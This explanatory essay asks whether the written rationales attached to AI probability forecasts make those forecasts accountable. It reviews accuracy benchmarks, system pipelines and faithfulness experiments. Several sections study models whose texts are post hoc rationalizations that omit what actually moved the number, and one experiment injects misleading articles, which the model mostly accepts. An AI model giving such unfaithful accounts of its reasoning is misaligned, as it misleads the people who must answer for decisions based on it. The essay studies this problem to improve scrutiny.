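# Do Written Rationales Make AI Probability Forecasts Accountable?

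## AI forecasts, written rationales and what accountability requires

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a fixed research procedure, that gives probabilities for future events, such as a central bank cutting interest rates in March or a government falling within the year. Companies now sell these forecasts, commonly with a written rationale, a short text that readers take as the reasons for the probability. Readers can eventually judge the probabilities against what happens, but they might hope to use the rationale to question a forecast sooner and to hold somebody responsible for it.

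A forecast from the summer of 2026 shows what such a product looks like. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started Intercept, a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes asking a system built by the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Two minutes in, the system had started three subagents (separate model runs that each do part of the work) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, and at a cost of $8, it returned a probability of 7%, four numbered reasons and a list of 212 sources.

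The four reasons were roughly these. First, more than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed. Second, under Intercept's own plan, a commercial product is at least five to seven years away, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use. Third, people may not bother to use nasal sprays regularly against a mild illness, and cleaning the air in buildings is expensive and may not work; a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant reduction in infections. Fourth, the United States keeps no routine count of colds, so even if they halved, it would be hard to show.

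Alexander then put the question to a rival system from the company Preseen, which gave 8.8%, and to a human superforecaster (the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for someone with an unusually good forecasting record). She gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one reads the question's ambiguous wording. The three answers are close, but forecasters can agree and still be wrong, and nobody will know the answer to the question about colds before 2040.

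### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply. For example, about seven in a hundred of the events it gives a 7% chance should happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In a spring 2026 tournament for AI systems on the forecasting website Metaculus, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. Anyone who had guessed that share in advance and given 33% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated.

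The Brier score measures accuracy question by question. It is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A 7% forecast scores 0.07² = 0.0049 if colds do not halve, and 0.93² = 0.8649 if they do. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Someone who gives 33% to everything would average about 0.22 on the Metaculus questions, hardly better than the 0.25 that comes from giving 50% every time. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by shading the number.

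For the colds forecast, however, the Brier score will not show which company had the better forecast, since events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen. If colds do not halve, FutureSearch's 7% will score 0.0049 and Preseen's 8.8% will score 0.0077, so FutureSearch will have the lower, better score. If they do halve, Preseen will have the better score, 0.8317 to 0.8649. The written reasons also don't affect the score. FutureSearch's system would get the same score if it had given 7% with four different reasons, or four false ones.

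### How accurate AI forecasters are

Scores over many questions do indicate how skilled a forecaster is, and the best AI forecasters now score about as well as skilled people. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. It generates some questions automatically from data series such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The market and platform questions more often concern one-off events.

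The accuracy gap between AI models and superforecasters closed quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, trailed the superforecasters with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081. In the spring of 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* still put the humans ahead by 0.017, about a year of progress, and projected parity in November. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters'. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would leave it at least as far behind as it was in about four samples out of ten.

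Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports later scores on the benchmark's index, where perfect forecasts earn 100 and always forecasting 50% earns 50. The typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Harford points out that a forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that then happened and 31.1% to every event that did not. That is a Brier score of about 0.097, compared with 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

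The comparison has a serious weakness. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the humans worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair.

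Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having professionals and AI systems ("bots") compete in the same season. Its latest report, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), was published on 1 December 2026. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than nine times in ten. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The full field of bots did worse than the top ten, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

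This evidence covers traditional forecasting questions, most of which resolve soon. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how far the accuracy extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions (if one party wins the election, how likely is a market crash?). About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. Both human and AI forecasters have done badly on questions about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. Alexander counts this among their many underestimates of how fast AI is progressing.

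The colds forecast lies well outside the tested range because it looks fourteen years ahead and concerns a project with no close precedent. Forecasters disagree about whether a good track record is enough to justify trust in a forecast, but the record helps least on a question like this one, so trust has to depend more on the reasons. Decision makers want the reasons in any case. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a human forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that they need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so, and that a bare probability leaves them unsure what to do.

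### Explanation, justification and rationalization

In FutureSearch's third reason, a reader can understand the sentence about the trial of ultraviolet light in two ways.

A rationale that cites the trial may be an explanation, meaning an account of what caused the judgment. In that case, the system would have returned a probability higher than 7% without the trial. Or the rationale may be a justification, meaning an account of why the judgment is reasonable, whatever caused it. The trial can justify the forecast even if it never influenced the number, as long as it exists, is sound and bears on the question.

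Suppose the system had arrived at roughly 7% only because ambitious medical projects seldom succeed, and had then collected findings that fit a low number. The sentence about the trial would be a post hoc rationalization, meaning a reason that was added after the decision and did not influence it. The trial would still be real and relevant, and the rationale could match the honest version word for word.

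The difference between a true explanation and a rationalization shows when somebody objects. Suppose a specialist finds a flaw in the trial and the trial is dropped from the evidence. If the sentence was a true explanation, the probability should rise. If it was a rationalization, the probability will stay where it was and the next version of the text will give some other reason, even though the specialist was right. A reader can't detect this by checking the 212 sources, because they show whether the trial exists and what it found, but not how it affected the probability. Human experts rationalize too; in Harford's phrase, they and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification".

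Many language models generate a long working text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving an answer. The reader may or may not see this trace. The rationale is the text the reader does see, and it may be a different document. In the colds example, the rationale opens with "The agents' reasoning centers on", so Alexander was reading a summary of work by several agents. Such a summary may not report what is in the traces, which may themselves not report what drove the agents' answers. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which a text reports what actually drove a model's output.

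A rationale sometimes seems to admit a forecaster's weakness. The Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions and found that it did no better or worse than the market. Good Judgment pointed out that the system's rationale for the April 2026 meeting said it "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and argued that a forecaster so dependent on the market cannot identify the market's errors. This criticism shows how a rationale could help outsiders scrutinize a forecast, but it assumes that the rationale accurately describes how the system made its forecast. The system's similar performance to the market gives that assumption some support, though a system that reached the market's figure independently would have the same score.

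### Accountability, and whose it is

In everyday use, "accountability" can mean almost any kind of good or open conduct. Mark Bovens (2007), writing about European Union institutions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether accountability existed at all. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Consequences range from fines to a ruined public image, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, have no formal power to punish anyone but still obtain redress.

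Bovens insists that transparency does not meet this definition. Open records give a forum material to examine, but they do not ensure that any particular forum will examine it. The possibility of consequences turns the release of information into accountability, even if nobody ever imposes them.

By this standard, the colds rationale mostly provides transparency. Alexander could check the sources and request further forecasts, some of which the text suggested at the end. Bovens would count the possible bad publicity as a consequence. But in the exchange as Alexander describes it, nobody was obliged to answer if one of the reasons proved false. The definition also requires the actor both to explain and to justify, so even where that duty existed, a text that justified the number without explaining it would meet only half of it.

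An actor must account for its conduct, which helps with forecasts that resolve late. A later restatement, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, describes the actor as giving information about procedures, performance or outcomes. A track record is information about performance, while a faithful rationale is information about procedure, which a forum can examine in 2026 even if the forecast doesn't resolve until 2040.

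Accountability also requires an actor who can be punished, which rules out the rationale itself. Suppose a health official refuses Intercept a grant and cites the 7% forecast. The model is a poor candidate for the accountable actor. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but the model cannot be fined, dismissed or required to answer to the applicant.

The maker is a better candidate for accountability. A company can owe duties, pay compensation and lose contracts, and a forum can hold it to account without finding out which employee did what. Bovens calls this corporate accountability. It addresses what he calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for which part. AI forecasting creates a new form of this problem. One company typically builds the research procedure around another company's model, third parties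 write the articles it finds, and the customer words the question.

The official who made the decision already answers to a minister and perhaps to a court. The official can explain why the department relied on the forecast, but can only pass on the rationale's explanation of why the forecast was 7% and not 20%. If the rationale does not include what moved the number, the official will give the forum a false account in good faith. It is therefore sensible for the maker to answer for the forecast and its rationale, and for the official to answer for relying on them.

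Both depend on the rationale, which can serve them only under three conditions. First, the text must report what determined the probability. Second, a reader must be able to judge the reasons, not just find them persuasive. FutureSearch's fourth reason, for instance, sounds as weighty as the others, but the lack of a routine count of colds affects whether anyone could prove a halving and has little bearing on whether colds will halve. Third, someone must be able to act on that judgment, so that the maker has to correct the forecast or the official has to reconsider the grant.

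## How a forecasting system produces its number and its text

If a system changes a probability after the model has written its rationale, the rationale cannot fully explain the final number. Many current systems make such changes. Designs published in 2025 and 2026 show where the changes happen and how much of the number the rationale can still explain at each step.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater, gives one of the most detailed descriptions of a forecasting system. Ten runs of a language model research the same question independently, a "supervisor" model looks into their disagreements, and a formula then adjusts the result.

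### From the question to a first probability

The model receives the question, the rules for deciding the outcome and the date. It may also receive a number, such as the current market price. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, included that price in the prompt for prediction-market questions, which substantially improved accuracy. On similar questions, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096. When the prompt includes the price, a rationale that lists only news and arguments therefore omits an input that helped set the forecast.

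The model then generates search queries, receives short extracts and requests the full text of some articles. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster, AlphaBet, to do its own research. Each of its searches returns five results by default, with an extract of about 280 characters from each. An article can therefore influence the forecast when the model has seen only a few sentences of it.

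Search makes a system's probabilities more accurate. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 past events using only news from before each forecast date, and research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12. On 64 live market questions, Bridgewater's system had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The score without search is worse than the system would have received for answering 50% every time.

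A system can keep an exact log of its queries and articles, so a text can accurately report what the model had available at this stage. But as with the 212 sources on colds, the log doesn't show which articles affected the number. When Ye and colleagues tested AlphaBet against Murphy's method, one of their prompts required the model to cite each new search result and explain how it affected the forecast. The prompt also included a warning that a citation is "NOT semantic proof of evidence use".

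Next, the model generates a reasoning trace and states a probability. Alur and colleagues print part of a trace on whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later. The trace starts from the 14 years the record had already lasted, which implied a chance above 99% of surviving any given week. It then mentions the approaching Paris Olympics and the risk of a faulty Wikipedia update, and lowers the forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for such events. Text and number fit best at this stage, because the trace leads to 97% and the model generated that figure with the trace already in its context. This does not show that the reasoning produced the figure.

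Murphy's design gives readers more information. After each search, the model updates a short record of its current probability, its confidence, the evidence on each side and the open questions. A reader could see, for example, that the probability fell from 40% to 25% just after a particular article arrived. Keeping the record improved accuracy for two of the three models tested, though Murphy does not know why it didn't help the third. The record is still the model's own account of its evidence, and the final figure may not match it exactly because the system limits submissions to between 2% and 98%. A run whose reasoning ends at 1% submits 2%.

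### Combining the runs

Runs on the same question can differ widely. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs started at 50% and then moved apart as their searches found different evidence, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averaging runs removes some of this noise. On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.1182 for a single run and 0.1140 for the mean of ten. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, 86% of the winning bots in fall 2025 combined several forecasts.

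When a system averages the probabilities from several runs, each trace can explain its own run's probability, but no trace leads to the final average. The traces may even contradict each other, since a run at 4% and a run at 30% can rest on incompatible claims and both count toward the average.

A system could keep one text to explain its number by choosing the best run and showing that run's text. Alur and colleagues had a model pick one of the ten forecasts, and it scored 0.1191, hardly better than the 0.1199 for a single run in that comparison. They also had a model weigh all ten and write its own estimate, which would likewise leave one text. That method scored 0.1168, still worse than the simple mean, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

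Their supervisor did better, with a score of 0.1125. It identifies disagreements among the runs, searches for facts that might settle them and produces a new forecast with a confidence level. The system replaces the mean with the new forecast if the confidence is high, and keeps the mean if it is medium or low. The supervisor's reasoning therefore affects the final number only in some cases, and a reader could not tell which from the reasoning alone. When Murphy tried a version of this method, however, the simple mean was more accurate.

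### Correcting the result

Bridgewater's last step is a statistical correction called Platt scaling. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, giving probabilities too close to 50%, and they suspect that the models' general training is responsible. The correction works on the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Multiplying the log-odds by a number greater than 1 pushes every forecast away from 50%:

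corrected log-odds = √3 × ln(p / (1 − p))

Applied to the mean of ten runs, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had brought.

Suppose that five runs on the question about colds give 4, 6, 7, 12 and 30%. (These runs are invented, and FutureSearch's 7% may have arisen differently.) The median is 7%, with log-odds of about −2.59. Multiplying by √3 gives −4.48, or a probability of about 1.1%. This lowers the forecast from roughly 1 in 14 to 1 in 90, though none of the runs contains an argument for 1.1%.

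The choice of how to combine the runs matters too:

| Method of combining the five runs | Combined forecast | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.0% | 1.1% |
| Mean of the log-odds | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Mean of the probabilities | 11.8% | 3.0% |

All three corrected forecasts are lower than the lowest of the five runs. The largest corrected forecast is nearly three times the smallest, although all three have the same evidence and reasoning.

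The correction can also undo an adjustment that the trace gives reasons for. The trace on Cielo's record explained why the forecast should be a little lower than 98%, but if the combined forecast had been 97%, the formula would have raised it to 99.8%.

If a system's past forecasts were too close to 50%, moving the next one further from 50% will probably help on average. This is a good reason for the correction, but it applies to forecasts in general and doesn't draw on any facts about nasal sprays or vaccines. The correction also makes a forecast worse when the original is on the wrong side of 50%. Its size is partly a choice. Alur and colleagues took their multiplier, √3, from earlier research to avoid fitting the formula too closely to their test questions. A multiplier of 2.27 would have worked best on those questions, and it would turn the 7% into 0.3%. Murphy found no clear overall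 gain from correcting the main model in his study.

But the maker fully knows these steps, unlike the model's internal processing. A rationale could truthfully state that five runs gave between 4% and 30%, that the system took the median, and that it then lowered the result to 1.1% because its forecasts tend to be too cautious. An official would then learn that the arguments about colds supported about 7%, and that the drop from there to 1.1% came from a general rule.

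### The text the reader sees

On its product page, *Forecast*, FutureSearch promises a forecast and a rationale for each question. When a system combines several runs, someone has to choose the source of that rationale. It could be the trace of one run, perhaps the median one. In the illustration, the reader would then see an argument for 7% beside a forecast of 1.1%.

A system can also have a model summarize all the runs. The summary can accurately describe the traces, including the 30% run and the reasons for it. But if the model is given the final figure and asked to explain it, it will probably produce reasons for 1.1% that no run gave. The text would read more smoothly than the first kind, but its account of the last step would be a post hoc rationalization.

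### What training rewards

Developers can train a model to forecast by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. AlphaBet's training used 1,028 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket, and the model made 16 attempts for each question and date. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted answers and invalid tool names. When an attempt beat the group's average, training made everything the model had generated in it more likely, including the reasoning and the search queries.

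Suppose the five invented runs were such a group and colds did not halve. The 30% run would have a Brier score of 0.09, worse than the group average of about 0.02, so training would make its whole text less likely, including any true sentences. Training would make the other four texts more likely, including any false reasons in them. If colds did halve, training would instead make the 30% and 12% texts more likely.

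This does put some indirect pressure on the model to describe the world accurately, because it generates its probability after the reasoning, and a misread article will tend to lead to a worse score. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the text correctly explains how the model reached its number. If the number really came from a habit of giving low probabilities to medical projects, a trace that attributes it to the ultraviolet trial earns the same reward as one that attributes it to the habit.

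One version of AlphaBet keeps a notebook of evidence between forecasts. Its prompt instructs the model to base its probabilities on the recorded evidence, but the reward checks the notebook only for the right structure and a probability that matches the submitted one.

Training can also change the number without changing the evidence. Ye and colleagues gave AlphaBet and the untrained version of the model the same articles. AlphaBet's Brier scores were better by about 0.06, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, and it kept part of this lead even when neither model had any articles. In a separate comparison, one way of scaling the rewards made the probabilities too extreme, although the model still picked the right outcome about as often. A list of sources cannot explain these differences, and a model has no obvious way to report them.

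Training by imitation instead rewards a model for producing text like another model's. For Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues trained a smaller model on the full transcripts of a larger one, and the smaller model's Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749 on the same 0-to-2 scale. If some of the larger model's reasons were rationalizations, the smaller one would learn to write those too.

### Asking for reasons in the prompt

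Much of a rationale's structure comes from instructions in the prompt. AlphaBet's prompt tells the model to begin with a base rate (how often similar events have happened), then set out the main factors for and against each outcome, and finally ask "what would have to be true for this forecast to be wrong?" Good human forecasters use similar methods, so one might expect the instructions to improve accuracy.

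Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested this on 100 ForecastBench questions. They compared a bare request for a probability with 37 variations, using four models from 2024. The table gives the average change in the Brier score for some of the prompts. Negative numbers mean better forecasts.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
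|---|---|
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Imagine that the forecast failed and explain why ("premortem") | −0.008 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning (update a starting probability on each piece of evidence) | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

The main analysis allowed for differences between questions and models and for the number of prompts tested. In it, both harmful effects were statistically significant, but none of the improvements was. A simpler analysis found small, significant gains for the base-rate prompt and two others. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising instructions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt reliably helped, and one written by superforecasters made the forecasts worse by 0.023.

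These models had no search tools, and their Brier scores of about 0.21 were not much better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. More capable systems may make better use of the same instructions. But on this evidence, improving accuracy is a weak reason to ask a model to write out base rates and counterarguments. Even if its score improved, that alone would not show that the model had used them.

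The harmful prompts show that instructions can affect the number. Forecasts were on average 13 percentage points away from 50% with the bare request, compared with 20 points with the request for Bayesian reasoning, which also produced less accurate forecasts. It is unclear whether the written calculation moved the forecasts or the instruction itself led the models to give more extreme probabilities.

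A model prompted to write a paragraph on the base rate will write one whether or not it used the base rate to produce its number. To find out whether the number depended on the base rate, researchers have to check whether it changes when they intervene, for example by removing a piece of evidence or making the model answer without the reasoning.

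## Tests of whether a forecaster's text reports what moved its number

The most direct evidence comes from experiments published in July 2026 on Eternis-Forecaster, a language model that Eternis trained to make forecasts. Researchers removed news articles from the model's prompt, added false ones and made the model answer without reasoning. They then compared the new forecasts and texts with the originals.

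The two versions tested have 8 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the models in leading forecasting systems. The texts are reasoning traces, not the finished rationales that companies show customers. An AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the results.

The questions are open-ended, such as which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper facing a terrorism charge. The model names a court and gives the probability that its answer is correct. The answer may differ from run to run.

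### Removing an article

Ablation removes an input to test whether a forecast depended on it. The researchers used 354 questions that came with at least one article and removed one article at a time from each prompt, which gave 1,303 removals. They ran each prompt three times, averaged the stated probabilities, and counted a removal as high-impact if the average moved by more than 5 percentage points.

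When the forecast changes, a faithful text should change too. Suppose removing the article on the ultraviolet trial raised the colds forecast from 7% to 13%. If the model gave the same reasons both times, its text did not report the article's influence on the forecast.

The researchers compared texts by averaging a score for shared words and a score for matching sequences of characters. Traces vary even when the prompt is identical, so the researchers first measured how similar the original traces were to one another. They counted a text as unchanged if, after the article was removed, it differed from the originals no more than the originals differed from one another.

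Changes in the forecast and changes in the text were only weakly related. Their Spearman correlation was 0.215, where 1 would mean that ranking the removals by either change gave the same order, and about 0 would mean no relation. Of the 460 high-impact removals, 107 (23%) left the text unchanged.

These figures suggest that the trace did not reflect nearly a quarter of the influential articles, but they rely on similar wording as a crude sign of similar reasons. A trace that switches from "the trial found a reduction" to "the trial found no reduction" would look almost identical on both scores. A trace can also change its wording while keeping its reasons, and the researchers made this more likely by renumbering the remaining articles after each removal.

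Two articles may also report the same fact, such as the result of the ultraviolet trial. Removing one may not affect the forecast, because the other still supplies the finding. The test would then count neither article as influential, even if removing both would change the forecast a lot. Or the probability might move a little because the model now has one report instead of two, while the text still cites the trial. The test could count that as hidden influence, although the text gave the right reason.

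The test can also miss large changes. If the model switched from one court to another but gave 60% both times, the stated probability would not change.

### How much could be chance

Forecasts vary between runs even when the prompt stays the same. The researchers ran the original and altered prompts through the same procedure, so a difference in procedure could not have caused the shifts. They also allowed for random variation in the text, but for the probability they used the same 5-point cutoff on every question, regardless of how much the forecasts on that question vary between runs.

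Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of s. The average of three runs then has a standard deviation of s/√3, and the difference between two such averages has

s × √(2/3) ≈ 0.82s

If s is 8 percentage points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the difference is normally distributed, it would exceed 5 points in either direction about 44% of the time, even if the article had no influence.

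The spread for Eternis-Forecaster may be smaller than that. For another system, *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports an average standard deviation of 4.1 points across five runs of GPT-5.4 on each of 50 Polymarket questions. The table shows the calculation for three possible spreads, assuming that no article has any effect.

| Standard deviation of single runs | Chance of a shift above 5 points | Expected shifts among 1,303 removals |
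|---|---|---|
| 4.1 points | 14% | about 180 |
| 6.6 points | 35% | about 460 |
| 8.0 points | 44% | about 580 |

The researchers found 460 such shifts. A typical spread of 8 points is too large to fit their data, but a spread of 6.6 points could produce all 460 by chance. With a spread of 4.1 points, chance would account for at most about 180, and most of the high-impact removals would reflect real effects.

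Even then, chance could explain much of the hidden influence. If an article affects neither the number nor the text, the text has roughly an even chance of counting as unchanged. About 90 of the 107 cases of hidden influence could therefore come from the 180 chance shifts. This calculation is rough and takes its estimate of spread from a different system. All the removals for one question also share the same three original runs, so one odd run can make several articles look influential.

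The 23% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the model's text omits an influence. The true rate could also be higher, because the 77% of texts that did change may have changed without reporting the article's effect. The low correlation is similarly unreliable, because random noise in either measure pulls a correlation toward zero.

### Adding a false article

Injection is the reverse of ablation. For each of 489 questions, the researchers had Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write one misleading article, then added it to the prompt. They also used Claude Sonnet to judge whether each trace cited the article and whether it accepted the article's claims.

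Eternis-Forecaster followed the false article and cited it on 81.2% of the questions. It cited the article but did not follow it on 14.7%, and followed it without citing it on only 12 questions, or 2.5%. Each question had three runs, and the researchers counted the article as cited if any of the three cited it. When runs are counted separately, about 4% of those that followed the false article did not cite it.

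This looks far better than the 23% from ablation, but the injection test is easier to pass. A trace passes if it mentions the article, even as one of five considerations when the article actually decided the answer. The planted article was also deliberately misleading, and the model usually accepted it. Real articles often overlap and have smaller effects, which makes each one's influence harder to report.

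Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to challenge a forecast. If a false report about nasal sprays had changed the forecast on colds, a text like those tested would usually name the report, so a specialist could look it up and object. But the model accepted almost any plausible article, whatever its quality, so a text can faithfully report a bad reason for a poor forecast.

### Answering without reasoning

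The researchers also tested whether the reasoning changed the forecast. In a method called forced answering, they gave the 32-billion-parameter model an empty reasoning section followed by the opening of an answer, so it had to answer immediately. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning.

The model's confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning. Across the main test questions, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.90, and reasoning did not generally raise or lower confidence. On two other question sets, built from Al Jazeera news, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.78. The model's answer without reasoning matched its most common answer with reasoning on 67% of the main questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in the other two sets.

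Reasoning raised the model's accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main questions, and by less on the Al Jazeera ones. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, it corrected the answer after reasoning in only 4% of cases and settled on the same wrong answer in 72%. Reasoning mostly increased the probability the model gave to the answer it already ranked first.

For most questions, the model could have produced much the same forecast without writing any reasons. This weakens the case that the written reasons caused the number.

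The reasons may still be true. The articles were already in the prompt, so the model could have used them in its immediate answer and then described that use correctly in the trace. A run with reasoning could also depend on that reasoning, even if a run without reasoning reaches the same answer in a different way.

The two answers in the forced-answer test differed on 33% of the main questions, but some of those differences may be random variation between runs rather than an effect of reasoning. When the smaller model reasoned about the same question repeatedly, its answers often varied. Between 30% and 66% of its runs gave the most common answer, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed.

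Reasoning probably matters more in systems that do their own research. Eternis-Forecaster received all its articles at the start, whereas a system like AlphaBet generates search queries as it works. Reasoning that leads the model to search for ultraviolet trials, for example, can change the evidence and therefore the forecast, even if the model could answer immediately after reading the results. Forced answering at the end would not detect that influence.

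### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from them. In these tests, the researchers trained the probe on past answers labeled correct or incorrect, so it estimates the probability that the model's current answer is right. They did not train it to recognize lies or to identify which article influenced the forecast.

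The probe's probabilities were better calibrated than the ones the model stated. When the model stated about 93% confidence, its answers were correct only 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, they were correct 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for the stated probabilities and 4.4 for the probe's. Both sets of probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Probes separated them almost as well using activations from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, although they may only have been distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

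The researchers then compared the probe's shifts with the forecast's across all 1,792 removals and injections. The Spearman correlation was 0.565, and the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast in 83.6% of cases. In the 107 cases where the forecast moved and the text did not, the directions agreed 78.5% of the time.

The researchers call the probe a lie detector, which is too strong. Unsurprisingly, one measure of confidence follows another more closely than a text-similarity score does. The comparison is also uneven, because the text's correlation of 0.215 covers only the removals, while the probe's 0.565 includes the false articles, which the model usually accepted.

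The probe doesn't rule out chance in the 107 cases either, because researchers can take its reading partway through the reasoning. If the reasoning in a run happens to be more confident, both the probe's reading and the stated probability may rise, even if the missing article had no effect.

A probe gives someone questioning a forecast another estimate of the model's confidence, but it cannot supply a reason that the text left out. In the ablation test, the stated probability already showed a change, and removing the article indicated that the article was behind it. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of closed commercial systems normally lack.

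### Reasoning that follows its starting point

If a model has largely settled on a forecast before it reasons, its reasoning may tend to reinforce that forecast. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to measure this tendency that doesn't require the correct answers.

The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. A rational forecaster's beliefs can change, but the forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the change in advance. Someone who starts at 80% and expects to end up at 90% after thinking it over should already say 90%. For a belief b, this condition is

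E[b_after − b_before | b_before] = 0

In words, whatever the starting belief, the expected change is zero. To test this, He and colleagues fitted a straight line across many questions:

b_after − b_before = β₀ + M × b_before + error

M is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that higher starting beliefs tend to rise relative to lower ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

Across 18 combinations of model and prompt, every score for step-by-step reasoning on forecasting questions was positive, and 15 were statistically significant. The average was 0.037 per reasoning step. If a model started at 20% on one question and 80% on another, that score would widen the 60-point gap to about 62 points after one step and, if the same tendency continued, to about 72 points after five.

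Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong made little difference overall. Having two copies of a model debate opposite sides helped more, and none of the forecasting scores then differed significantly from zero.

In these tests, higher scores went with worse forecasts. By the trend across setups, forecasts were slightly more accurate than always answering 50% when the score was near zero, and slightly less accurate when it was 0.04. Alur and colleagues found that language models often start too close to 50%, so a positive score could partly reflect a useful correction outward, but that alone would not explain why higher scores went with worse forecasts. Reasoning still tended to move beliefs a little closer to the truth on average, so entrenchment weakened its benefit without always cancelling it.

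The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which did not search for new evidence. It also measured their beliefs indirectly. GPT-4o read each trace and gave its own probability after every step, so the score measures what a reader would conclude from the text, which may not match what the forecasting model was computing. Two human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4o's readings on a small sample.

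This measurement is relevant to written rationales because it concerns the text. Reasons that build steadily toward a conclusion may look like accumulating evidence even when they partly reflect the forecaster's starting point. But the score describes a tendency across many questions, so a reader of the colds forecast can't use it to determine whether those four reasons came from a fair search or from an early inclination toward a low number.

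### What labelling a rationale can show

Researchers can also label what finished rationales mention. This requires no access to the model, but it reveals less about what caused the forecast. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, with and without web search, and sorted 1,456 short rationales by the kinds of evidence mentioned.

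With search, the rationales mentioned recent form more often than without it (by 68.0 percentage points), as well as betting odds (60.2 points) and injuries or line-ups (53.0 points). Vague, unsupported claims became 18.1 points less common. A language model did most of the labelling, and a person checked 196 texts. The person and the model agreed at least 89.8% of the time on seven of the nine categories, but only 57.1% on mentions of the tournament context.

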